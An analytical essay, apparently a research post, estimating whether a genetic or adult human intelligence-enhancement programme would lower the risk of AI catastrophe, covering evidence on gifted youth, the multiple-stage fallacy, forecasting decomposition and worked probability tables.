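A second sample gave similar results. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 people whom Duke University had identified as equally gifted, with IQs of at least 160. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent had tenure and 9 per cent held patents.

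These rates are very high, but most of these people did not become researchers. The 392 publications average little more than one per person. If 10,000 enhanced people had careers like those in the two samples, about 750 to 1,130 would hold tenure, across all academic subjects. Perhaps a few dozen would work on AI alignment, unless the danger drew in many more. The people in the samples were also more able than a cohort with an average IQ of 150 would be.

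The best evidence on discovery itself comes from mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, tracked all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point, out of a possible 42, went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted success better than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments.

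So differences in ability still matter among people far above average, and they seem to matter most for exceptional work. Some of the link may arise because a high score raises a teenager's confidence or gets her into a better university, which Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot test directly. They treat the score as a measure of teenage problem-solving, which might come from practice as much as from genes.

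They also found that circumstances make a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Enhanced children would also need good teachers, jobs and colleagues, which a gene-based programme does not supply.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) extended the work to the other science Olympiads. About 1,000 students a year win medals, and medallists have gone on to win 10 per cent of the most prestigious science prizes. Only 3 per cent of gold medallists in mathematics win a major prize, though that is a remarkable rate for any group of teenagers.

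*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. According to Fortune (2026), the review covered 19 studies and 34,000 high achievers, including Nobel laureates and Olympic champions. Fortune also reports that among the very best adults, those who had performed better when young tended to reach lower peaks.

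Both findings can be true. Olympiad medallists win prizes at a far higher rate than other people, yet 90 per cent of the prizes go to people who never won a medal, because non-medallists are far more numerous. A comparison among people who have reached the top also hides whatever helped them get there. Height may not predict who scores most among professional basketball players, but it certainly helps people become professionals. In addition, the review's measure was early performance, which depends on training as well as ability. The review therefore gives more reason to doubt that anyone could pick out future Einsteins at 15 than to doubt that intelligence helps.

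### Beyond the existing range

The two samples of gifted adolescents reach an IQ of about 160 and a little beyond, which covers the level that strong enhancement would give an average child but not the 205 that Benson-Tilsen wants. The data show no sign that the benefits of ability level off before the top of the existing range, so it is reasonable to expect some further gain above it, though the size of that gain is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people beyond von Neumann's level would stop fooling themselves, but that would be a new quality of judgement, which Olympiad scores don't measure.

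Using prizes as the measure also exaggerates what a larger supply of talent would achieve. The number of Fields Medals is fixed, so twice as many brilliant mathematicians would win no more of them. They would probably make more discoveries, but comparing medallists with other mathematicians can't show how many more.

Alignment may also be a different kind of task. Agarwal and Gaule point out that Olympiad contestants work alone and have a few hours to solve problems with known solutions. Alignment researchers don't know whether a solution exists or even how to state the whole problem. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) found that careers in mathematics and science depend on traits besides mathematical talent, including spatial ability. And if AI keeps up its recent progress in mathematics, skill at well-defined problems might be what the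 world least needs from enhanced children by the time they grow up.

### Numbers for help and for harm

P(A|C,E) depends partly on how long enhanced people have before the point of no return, which might be one year or thirty. The middle estimate below gives them an even chance of having enough years to act and, if they have them, a one in five chance of averting the catastrophe by any of the four routes. The second figure is based on both the evidence that ability helps with discovery and the fact that everyone else has failed in these futures.

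The play-money prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* gives a rough comparison. Its traders choose among explanations for why AI might turn out well, and they put 7 per cent on a worldwide halt that lasts long enough for human enhancement, mind uploading or something similar. This is a share of the good outcomes, so it can't serve as P(A|C,E), and it also covers technologies other than enhancement. Still, it is a large share for a route that needs so much to go right, and a reader who trusts it should prefer the favourable column.

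Backfire is possible only if enhanced people are at work while the outcome is still open, in a future that would otherwise have ended safely. If that future would have been safe because alignment was manageable, there would be little harm they could do. If a ban had kept people safe, they might evade it or persuade others to drop it, and if nobody had found the ideas needed to build dangerous AI, they might find them. The middle estimate for the chance of backfire in this situation is 1 per cent, a tenth of the chance of rescue, because enhanced people would not want to die either and many safe futures would give them no opportunity to do damage.

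We can calculate the chance of being in that situation from the earlier estimates. With the middle values, and ignoring timing, the genetic route has about a 10 per cent chance of producing enough enhanced people, and the adult route has 4 per cent. AI probably arrives later in the safe futures, so we assume that 30 per cent of them are still undecided after 2060 and 45 per cent after 2045. The combined chance is then about 5 per cent. The same method gives roughly 0.2 per cent with the low values for enhancement and 25 per cent with the high ones.

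| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough years left to act | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Enhanced people avert the catastrophe, given the time | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **P(A\|C,E)** | **1%** | **10%** | **40%** |
| Backfire, if they are at work while a safe future is undecided | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| **P(B\|not C)**, with a 5% chance of that situation | **0.25%** | **0.05%** | **0.005%** |

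These figures leave out the effects of merely announcing a programme, which might calm the race to build AI or speed it up.

The programme lowers the risk only if the chance of rescue is high enough relative to the chance of backfire. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, enhanced people have to be about seven times as likely to avert a catastrophe, when they are in time to do so, as to cause one when the future would have been safe. The middle estimates make them ten times as likely, but raising the chance of backfire from 1 to 1.5 per cent would cancel the benefit. The required ratio falls to about 1.7 if the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and rises to about 32 if it is 5 per cent, the typical AI researcher's estimate. Someone who accepts that estimate and the middle values here should expect the programme to do slightly more harm than good.

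## Multiplying the factors without distorting the result

The case for the genetic route now rests on seven conditions. The first is that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, and the last is that enhanced people succeed in averting it. A person who knew nothing about any of the conditions might assign each a probability of 50 per cent and get a product of about 0.8 per cent. If she had grouped the same events into three conditions and assigned 50 per cent to each, she would have got 12.5 per cent.

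Multiplying is sound as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, as with the commuter's trains. Both groupings should then give the same answer, and if they don't, some of the guesses are wrong. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each a middling probability. He advises against using the method at all, so a critic who multiplies seven guesses to dismiss his case for enhancement should expect this objection.

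### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver, then editor of FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recalls the "six stages of doom" he foresaw for Trump: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the gathering of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 per cent.

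Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver's 2 per cent estimate was wrong, since events that unlikely sometimes happen. The later stages are a better test of his reasoning. If 50 per cent had been right for each stage, Trump would have had a 25 per cent chance after passing four of them. When he reached that point in late March 2016, prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent. Silver had moved away from his original numbers well before then. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his estimates rising to 5 per cent in September, 6 in November, about 7 in early December and 12 or 13 in early January. Even if we count the first two stages as passed by January, the original odds implied only 6 per cent.

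Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's view that Silver probably failed to condition on the earlier stages. Silver seems to have pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, but a Trump who got that far would already have shown that voters liked him more than Silver believed.

Another common fault is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to survive the sixth stage. Yudkowsky doubts that this fault affected Silver's forecast much, though he has often seen it matter elsewhere.

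The remaining fault is a preference for middling guesses. Someone reluctant to go above 80 per cent for any step will get 11 per cent at most from a chain of ten. If each step really has a 95 per cent chance, the correct answer is 60 per cent. A sceptic who wants a low number can also get one by adding more steps.

Slightly different guesses would have greatly changed Silver's answer. Raising each stage from 50 to 70 per cent gives a product of 12 per cent. In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he later wrote that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low but that 10 or 15 per cent would have been "entirely appropriate".

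Silver mostly blamed the lack of a statistical model behind his early forecasts. The Princeton neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang agreed, arguing in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) that the data had long pointed to Trump and that Silver went beyond them. On this account, Silver might have been just as wrong with a single guess that used no stages. But the two explanations are compatible, because a model built on past contests would have shown how often leading candidates survive each stage. Human enhancement has no comparable past cases from which to build such a model.

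### Supposing is weaker than learning

Yudkowsky adds that people can know they should condition on the earlier stages and still not adjust their estimates enough. It is hard for them to reason as they would if they had really been surprised four times.

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, found this effect in an experiment with 60 Princeton students about Bill Clinton's results in swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group learned from a website whether he had won or lost a particular state, then judged the chance that he had the same result in a second state. Another group made the same judgment after only *supposing* the result in the first state. A third group judged the second state without hearing about the first.

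The students who knew nothing about another state gave an average probability of 51 per cent. Those who supposed a result gave only 53 per cent on average, while those who learned it gave 64. The two states had gone the same way in 60 per cent of the pairs, so the students who learned the result were much closer to the truth. Those who supposed it scored no better for accuracy than if they had answered 50 per cent every time.

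An error of this size compounds over a chain. If five later stages each deserve 64 per cent and a forecaster gives each 53, the product will be about 60 per cent too low. However, the errors need not be underestimates. In two further experiments with decks of cards, students who supposed a fact were again less accurate than students who learned it, but the two groups' average estimates were almost the same. The experiments also tested quick judgements by undergraduates, and a forecaster who spends a week imagining each stage may do better.

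### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman agrees that people can mislead themselves by multiplying the probabilities of stages, but denies that he misled himself.

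He had made every probability conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, as he explained in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would fail covered only futures in which society had not collapsed. He also tried to imagine what success at earlier stages would imply. If technology had advanced far enough to scan a frozen brain, computers would probably be cheap, so he gave a low probability to the risk that running the scanned mind would cost too much. He concedes that imagining this is difficult, and that the difficulty is a reason to take the result less seriously.

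Kaufman could think of no other route likely enough to change the answer. He put the chance of physically reviving the body, instead of scanning the brain, below 0.1 per cent because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He admits that his first version had too many categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, and says he corrected this. He wanted cryonics to work and was not looking for a reason to refuse it. Before building the model, he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

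Kaufman also points out that businesses multiply stages successfully all the time. An online shop might estimate what share of visitors will view a product, what share of those will add it to the basket, and what share of those will pay. He says such estimates do much better than directly guessing the share of visitors who will buy.

Unlike Kaufman with cryonics, the shop can count how many people with something in their basket go on to pay, so the figure is already conditional on the earlier steps. It can also check the result of the multiplication against its sales. Researchers can measure some parts of the enhancement chain in a similar way, such as how well a polygenic score predicts differences between siblings. But nobody can count how often strongly enhanced people have averted a catastrophe.

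### Experiments on splitting a question

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested when multiplying separate guesses is more accurate than making a single one. They gave 280 people ten quantities to estimate, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the answer directly, while others estimated several components that the researchers then multiplied.

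Splitting estimates into factors helped with five of the six very large quantities. For car accidents, direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and multiplied guesses by a factor of 1.9. For the world's wheat harvest, splitting reduced the error from a factor of 46 to 7. But it made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 5, and multiplied guesses by a factor of 47.

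Splitting the immigrant question worked badly because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors did not cancel out. As MacGregor and Armstrong explain, if two estimates are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. Splitting therefore works best when people know little about the total, know more about the parts, and are unlikely to err in the same direction on all of them.

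The chance that enhancement averts a catastrophe meets the first of these conditions, since few people have any intuition for the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. It meets the second only partly. Estimating the gain from embryo selection separately is useful because there is evidence about it, but splitting "enhanced people avert the catastrophe" into five smaller steps is much less useful if all five are guesses. The experiments also used quantities with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the probability of an event that can happen only once.

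More recently, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasts of real events in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They took 500 questions about politics, economics and other current affairs. For each, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions that bore on the main one. A second model researched and answered these, and a third used the answers in its final forecast. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. The score is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50 per cent.

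The smaller questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecasts became better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happened closer to 70 per cent of the time, but slightly worse at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample of questions, the version with smaller questions scored better 94.4 per cent of the time, so luck could still explain the improvement. The extra research that went into the smaller questions could also explain it. The forecasting model used the answers to the smaller questions as evidence and never multiplied them, so the result supports breaking a problem into parts more than multiplying the parts.

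The same study suggests that middling guesses can also make a product too large. Across all 1,499 questions, about 29 per cent of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts were between 37 and 42 per cent. A forecaster who drifts towards the middle underestimates likely steps and overestimates unlikely ones. If the true chance that a genetic technique works in time is 5 per cent, the middle estimate of 30 per cent makes the enhancement chain's product six times too large.

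### Ten factors for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, provide a larger test of the method. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the probability between about 10 and 45 per cent. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities:

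| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
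| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They wrote that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and set out to show that theirs was fair. Their conditions were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and they adjusted the later probabilities to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. In that case, they expected chip factories to be built much faster than today, but also thought governments would be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

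Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, but some of its reasoning already looks too pessimistic. Its estimate of running costs assumed that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. Matching that on the best chips of 2023 would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall about 100,000-fold. The forecast gave a 16 per cent probability that costs would fall far enough, and most of that came from the possibility that AI would need much less computation than a brain. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems on hardware only a few years newer. This suggests that at least some expert reasoning needs far less computation than the forecast attributed to the brain.

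They also relied on the slow progress of self-driving cars, listing decades of missed predictions and pointing out that driving should be far easier than general intelligence. Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities. This weakens driving as evidence that something fundamental was missing, though it does not contradict them outright, because they wrote in a footnote that commercial success this decade would not surprise them. Their doubts about fast learning may still apply to physical work, since an AI that has to bake a hundred soufflés in sequence, improving its technique each time, cannot finish much faster than a person.

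Even if the first three conditions were already certain, the other seven would multiply to only 10 per cent. Yet the AI Futures Project now estimates a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Robots and electricity could lag behind, but the forecasts are so far apart that accepting both requires a strong reason to expect many years of delay.

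The later factors all depend partly on the date of success. A forecaster looking ahead from 2023 had to allow for 20 years in which a war or depression might interrupt progress. If all the technical steps were complete by 2032, less than half of that time would have passed, so the probabilities of avoiding war, pandemic and depression should all be higher. A forecaster who estimates each one separately can easily miss this common cause.

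### When the factors depend on something in common

Hidden correlation may distort the result more than missing routes do, since the usual chain has few realistic alternatives to its main path. One source of correlation is the forecaster's general outlook. A person who thinks biotechnology moves slowly will give low odds to a technique working, to its producing a large gain, and to its being widely used. If she then supposes that the technique has worked, she should also doubt her outlook, but it is much easier to change only the one assumption.

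A forecaster might equally trust two experts, a sceptic who gives each of four steps a 10 per cent chance and an enthusiast who gives each 70 per cent. If she averages their estimates to 40 per cent for every step and multiplies, she gets 2.6 per cent. But the chance that all four steps succeed is 24 per cent if the enthusiast is right and 0.01 per cent if the sceptic is right. The average of those is 12 per cent, almost five times her answer.

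Her mistake was to keep trusting both experts equally after each success. The first step has a 40 per cent chance. If it succeeds, the enthusiast is probably right, and the chance of the second rises to 63 per cent. If the successes continue, the third and fourth have chances of 69 and 70 per cent. A person should raise her estimates even if she doesn't understand why the enthusiast expects success, though not understanding makes this hard.

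Correlation can also make the true product smaller. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. In fast worlds, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent and enhancement has no chance of arriving in time. In slow worlds, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and enhancement has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time.

| | P(C) | P(E) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
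| **Slow** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.04** |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the true probability of both is 0.04. The danger is concentrated in the worlds where enhancement comes too late. In this example P(E|C) is 0.04/0.5, or 8 per cent, although enhancement has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time overall. The general rule is

average of a product = product of the averages + covariance.

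Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is −0.06, because one quantity is high where the other is low. In the two-expert example, the steps' probabilities were high together, so the covariance was positive and multiplying the averages gave too small an answer.

This affects the earlier middle estimate for enhanced children, which used a simple average of the fast and slow spreads to put 17.5 per cent of catastrophes after 2060. That average is right only if fast and slow worlds are equally likely *given* a catastrophe. If they are equally likely beforehand but catastrophe is four times as likely in the fast ones, four-fifths of catastrophes happen in fast worlds. Only 10 per cent then come after 2060, and the chance that the genetic route is in time falls from 1.8 to about 1 per cent.

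Ignoring the correlation between alternative routes can also make success look too likely, so someone can push an estimate up by adding routes as well as down by adding stages. The previous estimates gave enhanced people a combined 20 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe by any of four routes, if they had enough time. Giving each route a 20 per cent chance and treating the four as independent would raise the chance of at least one success to 59 per cent. That figure is too high because enhanced people who are too few, too inexperienced or uninterested in AI would probably fail at all four.

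### Averaging the answers instead of the inputs

Even if the factors are independent, multiplying a single best guess for each can give the wrong answer. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), using the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a galaxy with so many stars.

In Sandberg and colleagues' simplest example, the probability that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies were empty, because a few low draws are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

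The average number of civilisations is 100 by either method, because simulated galaxies with thousands of civilisations offset the empty ones. The best guesses went wrong only when Sandberg and colleagues used them to estimate the chance of an empty galaxy instead of the average. In the enhancement argument, if the factors of Δ are independent and each is an average over everything the forecaster thinks possible, their product is the right average for Δ. A spread around each factor then changes how confident she should be, but not the expected benefit.

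The hazard-rate calculation is different because it raises an uncertain number to the 40th and 50th powers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the yearly hazard of catastrophe is 30 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 2 per cent. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 reduces the risk by 0.00006 percentage points if the hazard is high and by 8.2 points if it is low. The expected benefit is therefore

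(0.8 × 0.00006) + (0.2 × 8.2) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

A forecaster who averages the hazards first gets 24.4 per cent a year. That rate gives a benefit of only 0.0013 points, which is over a thousand times too small. At a constant 24.4 per cent, the world almost never survives to year 40. In the original example, it has a fair chance of surviving that long if the hazard is low, and nearly all the benefit comes from that case.

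Survival is also evidence that the hazard is the lower one. After five years without a catastrophe, the probability of the lower hazard rises from 20 to 57 per cent, and by year 40 the lower hazard is almost certain. The average hazard among surviving worlds therefore falls over time, even though the hazard in each world stays the same. Using 24.4 per cent every year ignores this, much as Silver ignored, in his estimates for the later stages, what Trump would have shown by surviving the earlier ones.

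Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applies spreads to the danger from AI and calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. That usefully describes one forecaster's beliefs, but it can be a poor guide to action. In the hazard example, we probably live in a world where gaining ten years is almost worthless, yet a government that acted only on that most likely case would give up an expected gain of 1.6 percentage points. Ignoring small chances of large benefits requires a separate argument.

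The low estimate for the genetic route multiplies four low values. If each factor independently had a one in ten chance of being that low or lower, the chance that all four were would be one in 10,000. Multiplying all the lows and then all the highs therefore gives a much wider range than the range for any single factor, unless the same cause drives all the factors. A better method is to draw a value for every factor many times, as Sandberg and colleagues did, and to draw related factors together.

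### Checking a product

Anyone auditing a product of this kind can work through the following checks.

1. **Look for ways round each condition.** The effect of merely announcing a programme, for example, needs its own term in the sum.
2. **Describe the world before estimating the next factor.** For the chance that enhanced people succeed, the description might read: "It is 2062. Thousands of people with IQs around 150 are at work. Nobody else has found a way to prevent the catastrophe." A forecaster who has pictured an ordinary future should start again.
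3. **Join neighbouring conditions and guess again.** The middle estimates give a 21 per cent chance that a genetic technique works in time and adds at least 30 points. If a direct guess at both together is 5 per cent, at least one of the estimates needs to change.
4. **Find the common causes.** The date of powerful AI affects almost every factor, and the difficulty of the biology affects several. Do the whole multiplication separately for each combination, then average the results according to how likely each combination is.
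5. **Set each factor to 100 per cent in turn.** In the 2043 forecast, this multiplies the answer by six for running costs and by barely more than one for depressions. The factors that matter most deserve the most research.
6. **Decide beforehand what answer would change the decision.** Kaufman did this with cryonics, and it makes it harder to adjust the guesses afterwards until they support what one already wanted to do.
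7. **Write down what would count as passing each stage.** If a laboratory produces mature human eggs from stem cells, that stage becomes certain, and every later estimate needs another look as well.

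## A worked estimate for a programme, a funder and a couple

The difference made, Δ = P(C)·P(E|C)·P(A|C,E) − P(not C)·P(B|not C), depends on four probabilities. The table works through three sets of them to illustrate how Δ changes, and no forecaster has endorsed these values. The last two rows give the share of Δ for a funder who supplies a thousandth of the programme and for a couple who have one of its 100,000 enhanced children. A minus sign means that the action makes a catastrophe more likely.

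| | Case 1: high risk, slow AI | Case 2: moderate risk | Case 3: high risk, fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| P(E\|C) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| P(A\|C,E) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of averting a catastrophe** | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| P(B\|not C) | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| **Chance of backfire** | 0.005 | 0.00018 | 0.00001 |
| **Programme's Δ** | **0.025** | **0.00032** | **−0.000005** |
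| As odds | 1 in 40 | 1 in 3,100 | −1 in 200,000 |
| Funder's share | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 3.1 million | −1 in 200 million |
| Couple's share | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 310 million | −1 in 20 billion |

Case 1 is about as good as an advocate could reasonably hope for. The programme cuts the risk from 50 to 47.5 per cent, and backfire takes away only a sixth of the benefit. The 1 per cent chance of backfire is high because enhancement works so well. If it often produces enhanced people in time to avert a catastrophe, they will also be working in many futures that would have ended safely without them. If they are present in a quarter of those futures while the outcome is still open, and do fatal harm in 4 per cent of that quarter, the chance of backfire is 1 per cent.

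In case 2 the risk falls from 10 to 9.968 per cent. This case is close to the middle estimates for each factor, which would give 0.0006 − 0.0004 = 0.0002.

A high p(doom) does not guarantee a large Δ. Cases 1 and 3 have the same 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, yet the programme is a large success in case 1 and slightly harmful in case 3. Case 3 combines the low estimates for the biology with AI progress so fast that only one catastrophe in a hundred comes late enough for enhanced people to avert it. Even if catastrophe were certain in case 3, which would rule out backfire, the programme would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it.

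Case 3 comes out negative because of a chance of backfire of only one in 50,000. Enhanced people who are in a position to affect the outcome have a 10 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of causing one. But they are in that position in only one in 10,000 of the futures heading for catastrophe, compared with one in 500 of the safe ones. If AI is going to kill everyone, it usually does so before they grow up, so most of the futures in which they do grow up would have been safe without them.

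### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from case 2, where Δ is 320 in a million, and replaces one input at a time with the least and most favourable of the earlier estimates.

| Input changed | Unfavourable value | Δ per million | Favourable value | Δ per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 5% | 60 | 50% | 2,400 |
| P(E\|C) | 0.1% | −170 | 17% | 1,520 |
| P(A\|C,E) | 1% | −130 | 40% | 1,820 |
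| P(B\|not C) | 0.25% | −1,750 | 0.005% | 455 |

The chance of catastrophe affects Δ most, but no value in this range makes the programme harmful. A higher P(C) means the programme has more catastrophe to avert and fewer safe futures to spoil. The chance of backfire has almost as large an effect, nearly all of it downwards. Removing backfire would raise Δ only to 500 in a million, but raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent would turn Δ negative. Nobody can estimate a probability that small to within a factor of three, so the sign of Δ is in doubt in case 2. In case 1, backfire would have to be six times as likely to cancel the benefit.

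Changing P(E|C) alone makes sense only if the reason is timing. Suppose a forecaster learns that catastrophes tend to come earlier than she thought, while the safe futures stay the same. The benefit shrinks but the harm does not, so Δ can turn negative, which would make the programme a mistake. If she learns instead that lab-grown eggs are harder to make, enhanced people become rarer in every future, and benefit and harm shrink together. Halving the chance that the technique works would halve Δ to 160 in a million, so the programme would matter less but still do more good than harm.

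Someone who can't choose between the three cases should average their results, weighting each by its probability. If case 1 has a 10 per cent chance, case 2 has 60 per cent and case 3 has 30 per cent, the average Δ is 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Case 1 contributes 93 per cent of that average, so the most useful thing to check is whether it deserves a 10 per cent chance. Refining the numbers in the other two cases would hardly change the result.

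### Benson-Tilsen's percentage point

Benson-Tilsen estimates that making the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 gains about a percentage point, which is less than half of Δ in case 1 and about 30 times Δ in case 2. When a commenter on *New cause area* objected that AI would come too soon, he repeated that the gain was at least about a point, even for someone who expects AI early. His older rule of thumb, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, gives a larger gain of between 3 and 5 points for a decade, since it says that starting *n* years earlier lowers the risk by *n*/2 or *n*/3 per cent.

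His figure is higher than case 2's mostly because he sets P(C) and P(A|C,E) to one and leaves out backfire. Doing the same in case 2 would raise Δ from 0.032 to 5 percentage points, a factor of more than 150. His figure is lower than 5 points partly because he estimates the value of speeding up enhancement by a decade, while case 2 compares having a programme with never having one.

We can also start from his one percentage point and multiply it by the missing factors. Case 2 has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance that enhanced people avert it, which together reduce one point to a hundredth of a point. The calculation also assumes that the technique works, raises IQ enough and reaches enough families. The middle estimate for those three together is about 10 per cent, which leaves a thousandth of a point, or one in 100,000, before subtracting anything for the risk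 of backfire.

He would reject some of those numbers. He is pessimistic about alignment, so a P(C) near one is his belief as well as a simplification. A P(A|C,E) near one is harder for him to defend. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a post for researchers seeking grants, the reply to a question about alignment is that more brainpower would give humanity a better chance, "though maybe not a high chance". Suppose P(C) is 95 per cent, enhanced people succeed 30 per cent of the time, and the most favourable values for biology and uptake combine to about 43 per cent. His one point then becomes about an eighth of a point. That is still a large effect for a small field, and it is closer than the full point to what his stated beliefs imply. He concedes in *New cause area* that some of his model's assumptions are "rather questionable".

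### What a thousandth of the programme costs

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that roughly $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop strong genetic enhancement within five or ten years. A thousandth of that is $200,000 to $1 million, which many foundations and some individuals could afford. Producing 100,000 children at Millidge's guess of $100,000 each would cost another $10 billion. A funder who also had to cover a thousandth of the births would therefore need at least $10 million more, and could avoid that expense only if parents or governments paid for the births.

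The Survival and Flourishing Fund made "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" one of three themes for its 2026 grants, along with climate change and animal welfare. Benson-Tilsen, who helps recommend which projects the fund supports, estimates the round at $2 million to $4 million. If all of that went towards a technology that cost $1 billion, it would pay for 0.2% to 0.4% of the total, and the round's Δ in case 1 would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000.

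These figures assume that every dollar has the average effect and that the other 99.9 per cent of the money is raised. If there were only a one in ten chance of raising it, and a partly funded programme achieved nothing, the funder's share in case 1 would fall from one in 40,000 to one in 400,000. Dividing the programme's Δ by a thousand also leaves out what a particular gift would buy. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, Benson-Tilsen tells donors that his two-person organisation already has enough to keep going, and that more money would pay for additions such as an organiser for its next summit, academic consultants and a video editor. These might be very good value in a field with so few people, or they might barely affect when the technology arrives.

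### If success needs a minimum number of people

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave two examples of how equal shares can mislead, which Philosophy Now retells. In one, five people save a hundred lives when four would have been enough. The fifth person's equal share is 20 lives, although her help saved nobody. In the other, all four rescuers are needed, and one of them could go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. His equal share is 25 lives, so leaving looks better, but if he leaves, the hundred people die.

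A couple may be in either position. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, calls a choice a "triggering case" when the result depends on whether enough people act. The usual advice is still to use the average effect per person, because the small chance of triggering the whole effect makes up for the larger chance of changing nothing. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes an example from Alastair Norcross. Suppose the poultry industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people give up chicken, and each of them used to eat 25 birds a year. One person who gives up chicken then has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut of 250,000 birds a year, so the expected cut is 25 birds, the same number she used to eat.

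Budolfson replies that people often know too much about the threshold for the averaging argument to work. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print 5,000 more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. By the averaging argument, each purchase should cause about one extra shirt to be printed. The true figure is close to zero, because a single purchase will almost never be the one that takes sales past 18,000.

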